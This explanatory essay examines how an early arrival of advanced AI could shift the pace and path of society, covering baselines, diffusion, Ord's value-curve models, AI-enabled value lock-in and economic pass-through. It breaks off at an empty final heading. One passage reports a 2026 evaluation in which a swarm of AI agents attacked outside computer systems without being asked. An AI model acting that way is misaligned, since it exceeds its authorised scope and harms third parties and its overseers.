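# How the early arrival of advanced AI could change the pace and path of society

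## What it means for AI to arrive early

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people use their minds for, such as reading, writing, planning and recognising what is in a picture. Advanced AI means AI able to do much of the cognitive work that skilled people now do, including research. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for something close to this, though some mean more by it. Most questions about advanced AI concern what it will do to work, wealth, government and safety. A separate question is how much would turn out differently, and how much would only happen earlier, if the technology came into use sooner than people expected or could prepare for. Economists, philosophers and forecasters have all studied this question, but they do not all mean the same thing by "early".

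### Early compared with what

AI can arrive early only relative to some other date. Suppose AI able to do most office work exists in 2030 instead of 2040. Anyone who wants to say what those ten years change first has to explain why 2040 is the date for comparison.

AI may be early compared with what people forecast. Its arrival would then disrupt plans based on the forecast. A student may have begun a long training in accountancy in 2028, for example, or a ministry may have scheduled its review of employment law for 2037. AI can also stop counting as early without any change in the technology, because forecasters revise their predictions. Katja Grace and her collaborators surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines would outperform people at every task, a higher bar than advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,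 2026), a review from the American policy institute RAND, reports that the median date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys. If such a machine arrived in 2050, it would be ten years early by the 2022 survey but three years late by the 2023 one. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND staff directed and checked it.)

2040 may instead be the year by which society would have been ready, with retraining schemes running, courts clear about who pays for a machine's mistakes, and engineers able to check what an AI system is doing. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, was talking about readiness when he said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years for AI. His remark accompanied Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a public statement by economists and AI researchers.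 In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

A country that had prepared well could be ready for advanced AI even if it arrived earlier than every forecast. A country with no relevant law in force could be unready even if AI arrived in the year everyone predicted. Extra years improve readiness only if people use them to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some preparations also have a deadline, and that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. If this is right, readiness depends on whether that work starts before the speed-up, as well as on how many years there are to prepare.

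The remaining possibility is that 2040 is when the same AI would have arrived under another policy, such as compulsory testing or an international limit on computer chips. "Early" then measures the effect of a policy choice, and the size of that effect depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that a slowdown might give developers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, which they could use to make it much safer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants many years of slowdown. The same arrival date is therefore slightly early compared with Amodei's alternative and very early compared with Lifland's. An ordinary forecast does not provide this comparison. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker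 who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

Whatever the source of the later date, the comparison needs a baseline, which is the course events would have taken had AI arrived then. If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2040, the baseline includes ten more years of elections, research, treaties and retirements. It also includes the reason AI would have arrived later. If legislators had insisted on a decade of testing, there would be ten years of test results and a trained body of inspectors by 2040. If investors had lost interest and the laboratories had closed, there would be neither, and there may be fewer people who understand the technology than there were in 2030. The 2030 arrival could therefore be harmful compared with the first baseline but not the second.

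### Arrival, deployment and diffusion

"AI arrives in 2030" could also refer to any of several dates. In the strict sense, arrival is the date a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it. Deployment is its release for real use, and diffusion is its spread through firms, states and households.

Other writers divide the process slightly differently. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide it into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review of their work, published in the online law journal Jotwell, illustrates these terms with examples from legal practice. A new language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's talk slides for *AI as Normal Technology* split diffusion into early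 adoption, when individuals make simple apps with AI, and later adaptation.

A hypothetical case shows how each date can change independently of the others. In January 2030, a laboratory finishes a model that drafts contracts as well as an experienced lawyer. It tests the model for eight months, so for most of the year almost nobody outside the laboratory has used it. Six law firms get access in September. The laboratory releases the model to the public in March 2031, and by 2036 half of all firms use it for ordinary work.

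If the laboratory finishes the model in July 2029 instead of January 2030, but a regulator still forbids any use before September 2030, the model arrives six months earlier and nothing else changes. If the laboratory finishes in January 2030 but skips its tests, the six firms have the model in February. But if insurers refuse until 2034 to cover mistakes in machine-drafted contracts, most other firms hold back as before, and half of the firms still won't be using the model until 2036. If the laboratory's dates stay the same but insurers start covering these mistakes in 2031, half of the firms may be using the model by 2033, three years sooner, even though it arrived no earlier.

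Sarma and colleagues write that legal, regulatory and strategic constraints may keep a system for some time inside the organisation that developed it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise separate what AI can do in research from whether companies use it. Even if AI could make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, companies might still employ the humans because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. They also allow for AI that becomes very good at improving AI but gains much less at other economically valuable tasks. Advanced AI may therefore arrive at different times for different kinds of work. AI that can do the work of an AI laboratory could exist years before AI that can run an insurance office.

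Whether the date of arrival or diffusion matters more depends on the effect. Wages across an economy respond mainly to diffusion, because a model can't replace workers until people use it. Some dangers can occur as soon as the technology arrives, before any customer adopts it. During an evaluation in 2026, for example, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at the company OpenAI attacked computer systems without being asked to. The targets included systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal but worries about what a more capable swarm could do.

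Distinguishing when a capability arrives from when its effects follow also resolves some apparent disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because one is dating a capability and the other its consequences. People who confuse the two dates may also favor different policies. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames held in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

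### Pace and path

Pace is how soon and how fast given changes happen, while path is which changes happen and where they end up. With a more detailed baseline, the office example can illustrate both.

In the baseline scenario, AI able to do most office work arrives in 2040, and five companies come to share the market for it. In 2048 parliament taxes the firms that gain most and spends the money on retraining. By 2050 businesses have handed half of their clerical work to AI.

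If advanced AI arrives in 2030, one possibility is that only the pace of change differs, and every event in the baseline happens ten years earlier. The same five companies share the market, parliament passes the same tax in 2038, and AI does half of clerical work by 2040. This matters a good deal to the people concerned. A clerk who would have kept her job until she retired in 2045 loses it in her fifties, and a patient gets a cheaper diagnosis while she can still benefit from it. But the country in 2060 looks roughly as it would have looked in 2070 in the baseline.

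In the other version, a single company has a working product in 2030, because the rivals that would have caught up by 2040 do not exist yet. The party in office has no policy on the matter and signs a contract with that company for the whole civil service, with no end date. The company grows rich enough to finance election campaigns, and different people win them. The retraining tax never reaches a vote. By 2060 machines do as much clerical work as in the baseline, but one firm owns them, other politicians hold power and the law protects the contract. The path has changed, because shifting the dates would not turn this history into the baseline. Such a change is not always for the worse, since the government of 2030 might have been more competent than the one in the baseline.

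MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that historical processes cannot all speed up equally, because people would still think, argue and learn at much the same speed as before and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules. If every process did speed up equally, the same events would come sooner and history would keep its course. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and riskier course.

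That is one participant's recollection attached to a thought experiment, so it shows how a change of speed could become a change of path, but not how often it would. It is also about speed rather than the starting date. If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2040 but then spreads no faster, officials have as many months for each decision as they would have had in the baseline, but they lack the decade beforehand. The trouble in that case comes from everything that did not move forward with the AI. The number of trained inspectors, the laws, the number of competing firms and the people in office are those of 2030 rather than 2040.

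Most real cases would probably involve changes in both pace and path. Medicine might get the same cures ten years sooner, while ownership of the drug industry develops in an entirely different way. It therefore makes sense to assess pace and path for each outcome, and to be wary of a single answer for society as a whole.

### Why the question is live

In 2026 the people who build, study and govern AI argued publicly about its pace. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the *We Must Act Now* statement in July. In September Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, agreed (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). President Trump dismissed the idea within two days, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Canada's prime minister,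 Mark Carney, said in November that international rules were overdue (The Standard, *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*).

By the end of that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had proposed legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, though he still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Senior Chinese specialists were not persuaded, and one of them, Gong Ke, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests (*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, The Free Press Journal).

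Experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI could emerge within five years, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, while the researchers in the 2023 survey put their stronger milestone at 2047. Different definitions explain part of such gaps, but Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions.

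If advanced AI arrives earlier, that can change how quickly firms and households adopt it, how much money, data and machine labour its use feeds back into AI research, and how long workers and legislatures have to adjust. It can also change what people learn about the technology before the stakes rise, how much risk of catastrophe they face along the way, and whether arrangements made in the first years become permanent.

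## When an earlier date changes the long-run course

An earlier date can affect people centuries later even if it does not change society's path. If every event comes ten years sooner, people in 2300 live in the world that would otherwise have existed in 2310, and they are better off if life is still improving then. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out how much such a shift is worth and compares it with changes that alter where humanity ends up.

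### The area under the curve

Ord draws a curve, v(t), whose height is how good things are for humanity at time t. What "good" means depends on one's ethics. For a classical utilitarian the height is all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering, while someone else might add knowledge, art or equality. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve from today (t = 0) until humanity ends (t = T):

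V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to T

Ord's approach only makes sense if value can be added up and every bit of it belongs to a particular time. Anyone who thinks that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live has to reject it, because that average doesn't belong to any particular time. Ord also gives a year in the far future the same weight as a year now, whereas economists often give later benefits less weight.

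He then considers four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier by some number of years, a. A speed-up runs through the same history at a faster rate, s, so that with s = 1.01 humanity does in 100 years what would have taken it 101. A gain adds a fixed amount, g, to the value of every moment, as might happen if people saved a species that would otherwise have died out. An enhancement multiplies the value of every moment by a factor, k, which better moral values could do if they lasted.

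Suppose value starts at 10 units a year and rises by one unit every year until humanity ends after a century. The total is 6,000 units. In a longer future, value rises to 110 in the same way, then stays there until humanity ends in year 1,000, and the total is 105,000. The table gives the extra value from a small change of each kind, assuming the end date stays fixed. In the formulas, v̄ is the average height of the curve.

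| Change | New curve | Extra value (Ord's formula) | 100-year future | 1,000-year future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 1 year | v(t + a) | about (v(T) − v(0)) × a | +100 | +99.5 |
| Speed-up of 1% | v(st) | about (v(T) − v̄) × (1 − 1/s) × T | +50 | +49.5 |
| Gain of 1 unit | v(t) + g | g × T | +100 | +1,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × v̄ × T | +60 | +1,050 |

If the future is ten times as long, the gain is worth ten times as much and the enhancement more than seventeen times as much. The advancement is worth about the same as before. The value of the speed-up doesn't grow either, because in this example there is nothing left to speed up once value has stopped rising.

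Ord warns that many apparent speed-ups, gains and enhancements would have happened later anyway, so causing them now only changes their date. Farming made human history move faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first probably caused an advancement rather than a speed-up. Similarly, a scientific discovery is usually not a permanent gain, because somebody else would have made it later. If AI that speeds up research will arrive by 2040 anyway, having it in 2030 is at most an advancement.

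### When the end moves as well

The formula for an advancement comes from dividing the area under the curve into three pieces. *A* is the value of the next *a* years, and *B* is the value of everything after that until humanity ends at time *T*. *C* is the value that the *a* years after *T* would have had if humanity had survived them.

The baseline consists of A and B. If everything moves forward by a years but humanity still ends at T, people skip A, reach B sooner and have time left over for C. The advancement is therefore worth C − A:

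(∫ v(t) dt, from T to T + a) − (∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to a)

In the 100-year example, a one-year advancement skips a year worth 10.5 units and adds one worth 110.5, for the net gain of 100 units shown in the table. For short shifts, the net change is approximately (v(T) − v(0)) × a. Ord calculates that this approximation is accurate to within 5 per cent for shifts of up to a year if value changes by less than 5 per cent annually. A ten-year shift is too long to rely on this approximation, but subtracting the value of the skipped years from the value of the added years still works.

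But the end date may move too. Suppose that humanity will eventually invent a weapon that destroys it soon afterwards. If all progress comes a year sooner, so does the weapon. People then skip A and live through B, but they never get C, so the advancement is worth −A, or −10.5 units in the example. The first year is missing, and the rest of history is the same but happens a year earlier. This is a loss unless life at present is worse than nothing.

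In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord concludes that nobody can tell whether advancing all progress is good without a view on how humanity will end. The date of an asteroid strike or the sun's death wouldn't depend on progress, but nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress did. Historians have shown in detail that progress has made lives longer and richer, but their evidence can't settle whether it also brings the end closer. Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, which leaves no end to bring closer.

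He does not claim that progress is bad, and he suggests a way to defend it. Let p be the chance that humanity's end date is fixed. Advancing progress by one year always removes a year like the present one, worth v(0), and with probability p it adds a final year worth v(T). On average it does good if p × v(T) is greater than v(0). If humanity's final year would be ten times as good as the present one, any chance of a fixed end date above 10 per cent is enough.

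This is a low threshold, but the tenfold figure is only an illustration. If humanity lasts until the stars burn out, its final years might be much better than ours, or they might be a long decline. If they are a decline, the best advancement is temporary. It brings everything forward until life is at its peak, then lets the original timetable resume. Its value is roughly the number of years shifted times how much better life is when the effect stops than it is now, whether or not the date of humanity's end is fixed. These calculations leave out any change in the total chance of catastrophe along the way.

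Besides extinction, the "end" could be a worldwide totalitarian regime that permanently makes life worse than it is today. Ord notes that the same reasoning applies to such a regime. The key question is then whether faster progress would make the regime take over sooner.

### If progress levels off

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different reason to think that faster progress matters little in the very long run. He accepts that it greatly helps people alive now and their grandchildren. But growth has physical limits, and he expects material progress to slow to almost nothing long before human society ends. Our distant descendants would then have about the same standard of living whether progress had been fast or slow. If someone had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, life in the nineteenth century would have been much better, but afterwards the same things would have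 happened a hundred years sooner.

Christiano also considers the objection that some dangers will come at the same time however fast society advances, so a more advanced society would be better prepared for them. He answers that people create nearly all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, so faster progress brings those problems forward about as much as the means of solving them.

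Ord agrees that if there is a plateau, the value of an advancement is limited because it doesn't grow with the length of the future. But with a fixed end date, a year's advancement still adds a year on the plateau, and if humanity has spread to billions of worlds by then, that year could be worth an enormous amount. Still, the plateau means other things are probably worth more. Ord estimates that if humanity would otherwise last a million years, bringing all progress forward by one year is about as valuable as raising the chance of surviving the dangers of our own time by one part in a million, and he thinks the second is much easier to do.

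Ord's answer covers only a pure advancement, in which science, laws, customs and morals all move forward together.

 

Ord uses the term "differential progress" for cases where some kinds of progress move ahead of others, and he thinks it could greatly change the shape of the curve or how long humanity lasts. An early arrival of AI is more like differential progress than a pure advancement, because laws and institutions don't move forward with AI.

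### How a head start can last

A mismatch between AI and everything around it may not last. Laws catch up and competitors appear, and by 2060 the country might look much as it would have anyway. A temporary difference has permanent effects only if something stops the world from returning to its old course.

Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of events, and they have studied this most closely in technology markets. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) contains the standard model. In an example with two AI systems for office work, law firms get 10 units more benefit from system A, and hospitals get 10 units more from system B. Each customer also makes a system worth one unit more to the next, because more people know how to use it and more programs work with it. Law firms and hospitals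 arrive in random order, and at first each buys the system that suits it. But if a run of law firms puts A more than 10 customers ahead, the next hospital will also choose A, and from then on nobody buys B. Chance eventually gives one system such a lead, and it may not be the system that would have served people better if everyone had adopted it.

Past spending can have a similar effect. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces how the keyboard layout of early typewriters survived after its mechanical purpose had gone. Typists had learned QWERTY, so employers bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. If they are right, QWERTY shows that an early standard can last, but not that the world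 lost much as a result.

The date of arrival affects which companies are in the market when the first customers choose. A company with no serious rival in 2030 can build a lead that it couldn't have built against four competitors in 2040. But such commercial leads usually end when something much better comes along, and a choice of office software probably won't still matter in a thousand years.

Political power might last longer. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China becoming dominant after building AI far more capable than people. The winner's system of government might later change a great deal, yet the long-run future could still depend on which country won. He expects AI that improves itself to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. If so, it could matter very much whether advanced AI arrives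 a few years earlier or later, since the leading country, its government and the values of the people in charge may all change in that time.

### Lock-in through AI

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. But rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow what they built. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove these obstacles.

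They say a feature of the world is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay the same. A society could be locked in to a cycle of booms and crashes, for example.

MacAskill summarises how a dominant government could use AI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
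2. It gives the system power to enforce it, perhaps by making all military and police robots obey.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original copy from time to time to check whether the systems now in charge have drifted from their goals.

No existing state has an equivalent of the last step. American judges have to interpret what James Madison meant, but these judges could ask the drafters directly. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

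The scheme works only if people can give an AI system a precise goal and confirm that the system has it. MacAskill acknowledges that the treaty version needs advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He also describes other routes to the same result. Leaders might live indefinitely, or parents and companies might choose the values of the people and machines that come after them. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first might keep them.

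A government would not need all this technology at the start. It might have enough to hold on to power for ten years, use that time to develop the means of holding on for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure forty more. That would give it seventy years in power, with each extension making the next one easier. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone can make a system of government permanent.

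In Ord's terms, lock-in can turn a temporary difference into a lasting enhancement, or into its opposite, a diminution. In the 1,000-year example, a permanent loss of 1 per cent removes 1,050 units, more than ten times what a year's advancement adds. So an earlier date that makes lock-in only slightly worse can do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of getting everything sooner. An earlier date could also improve the outcome, if the people in power in 2030 have better values than those who would have been in power in 2040. The date matters because it affects whose values get locked in and how much time people have had to improve them, but neither effect makes early lock-in more permanent than late lock-in.

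In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement rather than the output of a model, and it assumes that advanced AI will probably arrive in our lifetimes and set off explosive technological change.

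### Reasons to doubt lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias blog post reviewing MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson gives several reasons to doubt that AI would lock in values. AI that never dies might still change its mind. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, but their values often change completely. Software can also last forever, but in practice it has to be constantly altered and it decays. Even immortal AI systems with fixed values wouldn't necessarily rule anything, since they could keep competing with one another.

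Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument requires one power to both keep its values stable and take over the world. The only way he can see this happening is if a single AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

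Finnveden and his co-authors propose reloading an original copy of the AI system, which partly answers the point about drift, because a government could consult an unchanged system while a company can't consult its dead founders. But somebody would still have to obey the answer, and the proposal doesn't resolve Hanson's doubt that one group will come to dominate. The case for lock-in is weaker in a world with several strong powers, unless each can defend its territory indefinitely.

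Hanson also thinks that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill favours a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, but Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could become permanent. The same danger applies to delaying AI if enforcing the delay requires a powerful world body, so a later date isn't automatically safer.

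Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the argument is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case and describes his own main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

### Printing presses and ancient technology

No society has had the kind of AI that MacAskill describes, so we can't test his mechanism directly, but we can look at whether places that get an important technology early stay ahead. Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) studied the printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg developed in Mainz around 1450. Dittmar found that European cities where printers set up presses in the late 1400s grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

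Dittmar checked whether printers had simply chosen cities that were about to boom, and found that the printing cities had not been growing faster before the presses came. He also used distance from Mainz, since cities closer to it tended to get presses earlier. If distance affected growth only through printing, the differences in adoption that it explains give a fairer estimate of the press's effect, and these estimates supported his result. That condition may not hold perfectly, since the Reformation also began in Germany and could have changed nearby cities in other ways. Dittmar's measure of growth is also population, which can rise in one city because people move there from its neighbours. Other economists had found no effect of printing in figures for productivity or income per person.

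In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which technologies people had in 1000 BC, at the start of the Christian era and in 1500, in the territory of each present-day country. Societies that were ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next, and the link between technology in 1500 and income today was especially strong. They estimate that technological differences in 1500 account for 78 per cent of the present income gap between sub-Saharan Africa and western Europe. The link was even stronger when they measured each country's past technology by where its present inhabitants' ancestors lived, so that Australia, for instance, counted as largely European. This suggests that people carried much of the advantage with them when they migrated.

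A correlation over five centuries is harder to interpret than Dittmar's comparison. Good farmland or a strong state could have produced both early technology and later wealth. In that case, getting the technology earlier would by itself have had less effect on later wealth than the 78 per cent suggests. The data also record whether a society had a technology, but give little information about how many people used it.

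Both studies compare places with one another. If every European city had got the printing press fifty years earlier, the gaps between cities might have been the same, and neither study could show how different Europe as a whole would have become. They are therefore better evidence that it matters who gets AI first than that it matters when the world gets it. The advantages they examine also lasted for centuries, while the leaders could still lose them. Permanent lock-in would have to last thousands of times longer.

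## How long new capability takes to change the economy

Printers had brought the press to many European cities by 1500, but the faster growth Dittmar found came over the following century. Advanced AI may also exist for years before it changes economic output, because firms need other things to make much use of it. If AI arrives five years early but those things don't, its economic effects may come only slightly earlier, or no earlier.

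### From a working model to more output

Suppose an insurance company wants AI to settle claims for damaged cars, and a laboratory has built a model that judges a claim about as well as an experienced clerk. The company still has to find out whether the model is reliable enough for the whole job. If settling a claim takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes only about 82 per cent of claims without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it completes about 98 per cent. Until the model is reliable enough, somebody probably has to check every claim.

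Engineers also have to connect the model to the company's customer records and payment system, which may be decades old. Even then, the company may not settle many more claims. If every claim still needs the same manager's signature, claims will wait for her instead of the clerks. The company has to reorganise by deciding which claims need a signature and changing people's jobs to match. It has to pay for training, tidier records and computing power, and somebody has to supply the electricity. It may also need permission, for example if the law requires a person to approve every refusal.

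Economists call the things that make a technology more useful its complements. Missing complements can delay the effects of AI for a long time, but its early arrival would be just as important.

### When five years early means one year early

Pass-through is the share of a change in AI's arrival date that carries over to the date of its effects. Suppose an AI model that can process insurance claims arrives in 2030 instead of 2035. Insurers also need a new law before they can use it, and that law will come into force in 2034 either way. The effects therefore begin in 2034 instead of 2035. The model arrives five years earlier but its effects begin only one year earlier, so pass-through is 20 per cent.

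Now suppose insurers need no new law, but need ten years to reorganise and can't start until they have the model. The effects then come in 2040 instead of 2045, the full five years earlier, so pass-through is 100 per cent. This is true even though insurers wait much longer for the benefits than they did for the law.

| What the effects require | If AI arrives in 2035 | If AI arrives in 2030 | Pass-through |
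|---|---|---|---|
| A law in force from 2034 | 2035 | 2034 | 20% |
| A law in force from 2036 | 2036 | 2036 | 0% |
| Ten years of reorganisation | 2045 | 2040 | 100% |
| The 2034 law and reorganisation, which can start before the law | 2045 | 2040 | 100% |
| The 2034 law and reorganisation, which can start only after the law | 2045 | 2044 | 20% |

How quickly a new AI capability changes the economy therefore depends on which of the other changes it needs follow a set schedule and which respond to AI's use. Elections, long outsourcing contracts and power lines already under construction mostly follow a set schedule. Staff training, software that connects AI to old records, and court rulings on AI's mistakes mostly have to wait until people use it. Electricity supply could follow either pattern. A utility may stick to a building plan it made years ago, or AI companies may order their own generators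 as soon as they need them.

Pass-through also depends on expectations. If insurers had expected the model in 2035, they might have started their ten-year reorganisation in 2030 and finished in 2040. If the model instead arrives unexpectedly in 2030, they start then and still finish in 2040. Pass-through is zero in this case, even though reorganisation would normally respond to deployment.

Pass-through measures only when effects arrive. By the time the 2034 law comes into force, AI has had four more years to improve, and many insurers may be ready to adopt it at once. The effects come only a year early, but they could be much more sudden than in the baseline.

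### Electric motors and the J-curve

The history of electricity includes complements of both kinds. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David notes that Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings.

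Engineers could not learn to design such factories until they had electric motors, so the timing of this complement depended on when motors were deployed. But an owner with a sound old building had little reason to replace it until it wore out, and when that happened depended on when it was built. If electric motors had come ten years earlier, engineers would have started learning sooner, but some of the old factories would have been newer and less worth replacing.

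Productivity may seem to fall while firms reorganise. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Say a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year, then moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. It now makes 90 units with the same 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. The ten people are producing a better way of working, but national accounts mostly leave that out. When they go back to their old jobs and the firm makes 130 units, its productivity growth looks better than it was, because nobody counted the earlier investment. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

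Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent above the official level if the accounts had included the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. Because anyone can use the J-curve to excuse a disappointing figure, it is a good explanation only if there is separate evidence that firms are making the hidden investment.

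### What past adoption can tell us

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Pass-through depends on whether the lag changes with the date of invention, not on how long the lag is. If the lag were always 45 years, a technology invented ten years earlier would reach people ten years earlier. But if the lag gets four years shorter with each decade, because people are richer and better educated and news travels faster, a technology invented ten years earlier has a lag of 49 years. It reaches people only six years earlier, so pass-through is 60 per cent. Recent technologies may instead have spread faster because they are easier to adopt, as a mobile phone is easier to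 adopt than a railway. In that case, an earlier invention date wouldn't lengthen the lag, and pass-through would be closer to 100 per cent.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

Even when firms have adopted AI for many tasks, the tasks it can't do may limit what they produce. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a simple formula to explain it:

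Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are poor substitutes, and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, however much there is of the others. Economists call such tasks weak links.

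With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Ten tasks with an output of 1,000 each then give a total of 100. If AI does an unlimited amount of one task, the total rises only to 111. With five unlimited tasks it reaches 200, and with nine it reaches 1,000, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The gains are larger if workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining ones. With five unlimited tasks, the total is then 400.

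Getting AI earlier can bring some economic gains forward more than others. If AI takes over five office tasks in 2030 instead of 2035, output rises from 100 to 200 five years sooner. Going from 200 to 1,000 also requires machines for four other tasks, such as fitting pipes or lifting patients, and better office software may not bring those machines any sooner.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller version of the model to American data. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and machines had only got better at the tasks they already did, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers or more machines can't account for. They expect annual growth to reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the general historical pattern. If AI instead makes the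 whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

Jones and Tonetti call these results preliminary. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". The results also depend on tasks remaining poor substitutes for one another. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because he or she expects automation to come sooner than they do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints.

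Economists who expect modest gains disagree on the numbers. As Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Aghion and Simon Bunel put the figure at 0.7. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) argues that the effects will be modest even though AI will keep improving very rapidly.

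Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may speed up the risks, because somebody can do great damage by breaking a single link. A criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system doesn't need AI that can also do plumbing. The pass-through could therefore be close to 100 per cent for some harms even if it is low for economic growth.

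### Code written and software released

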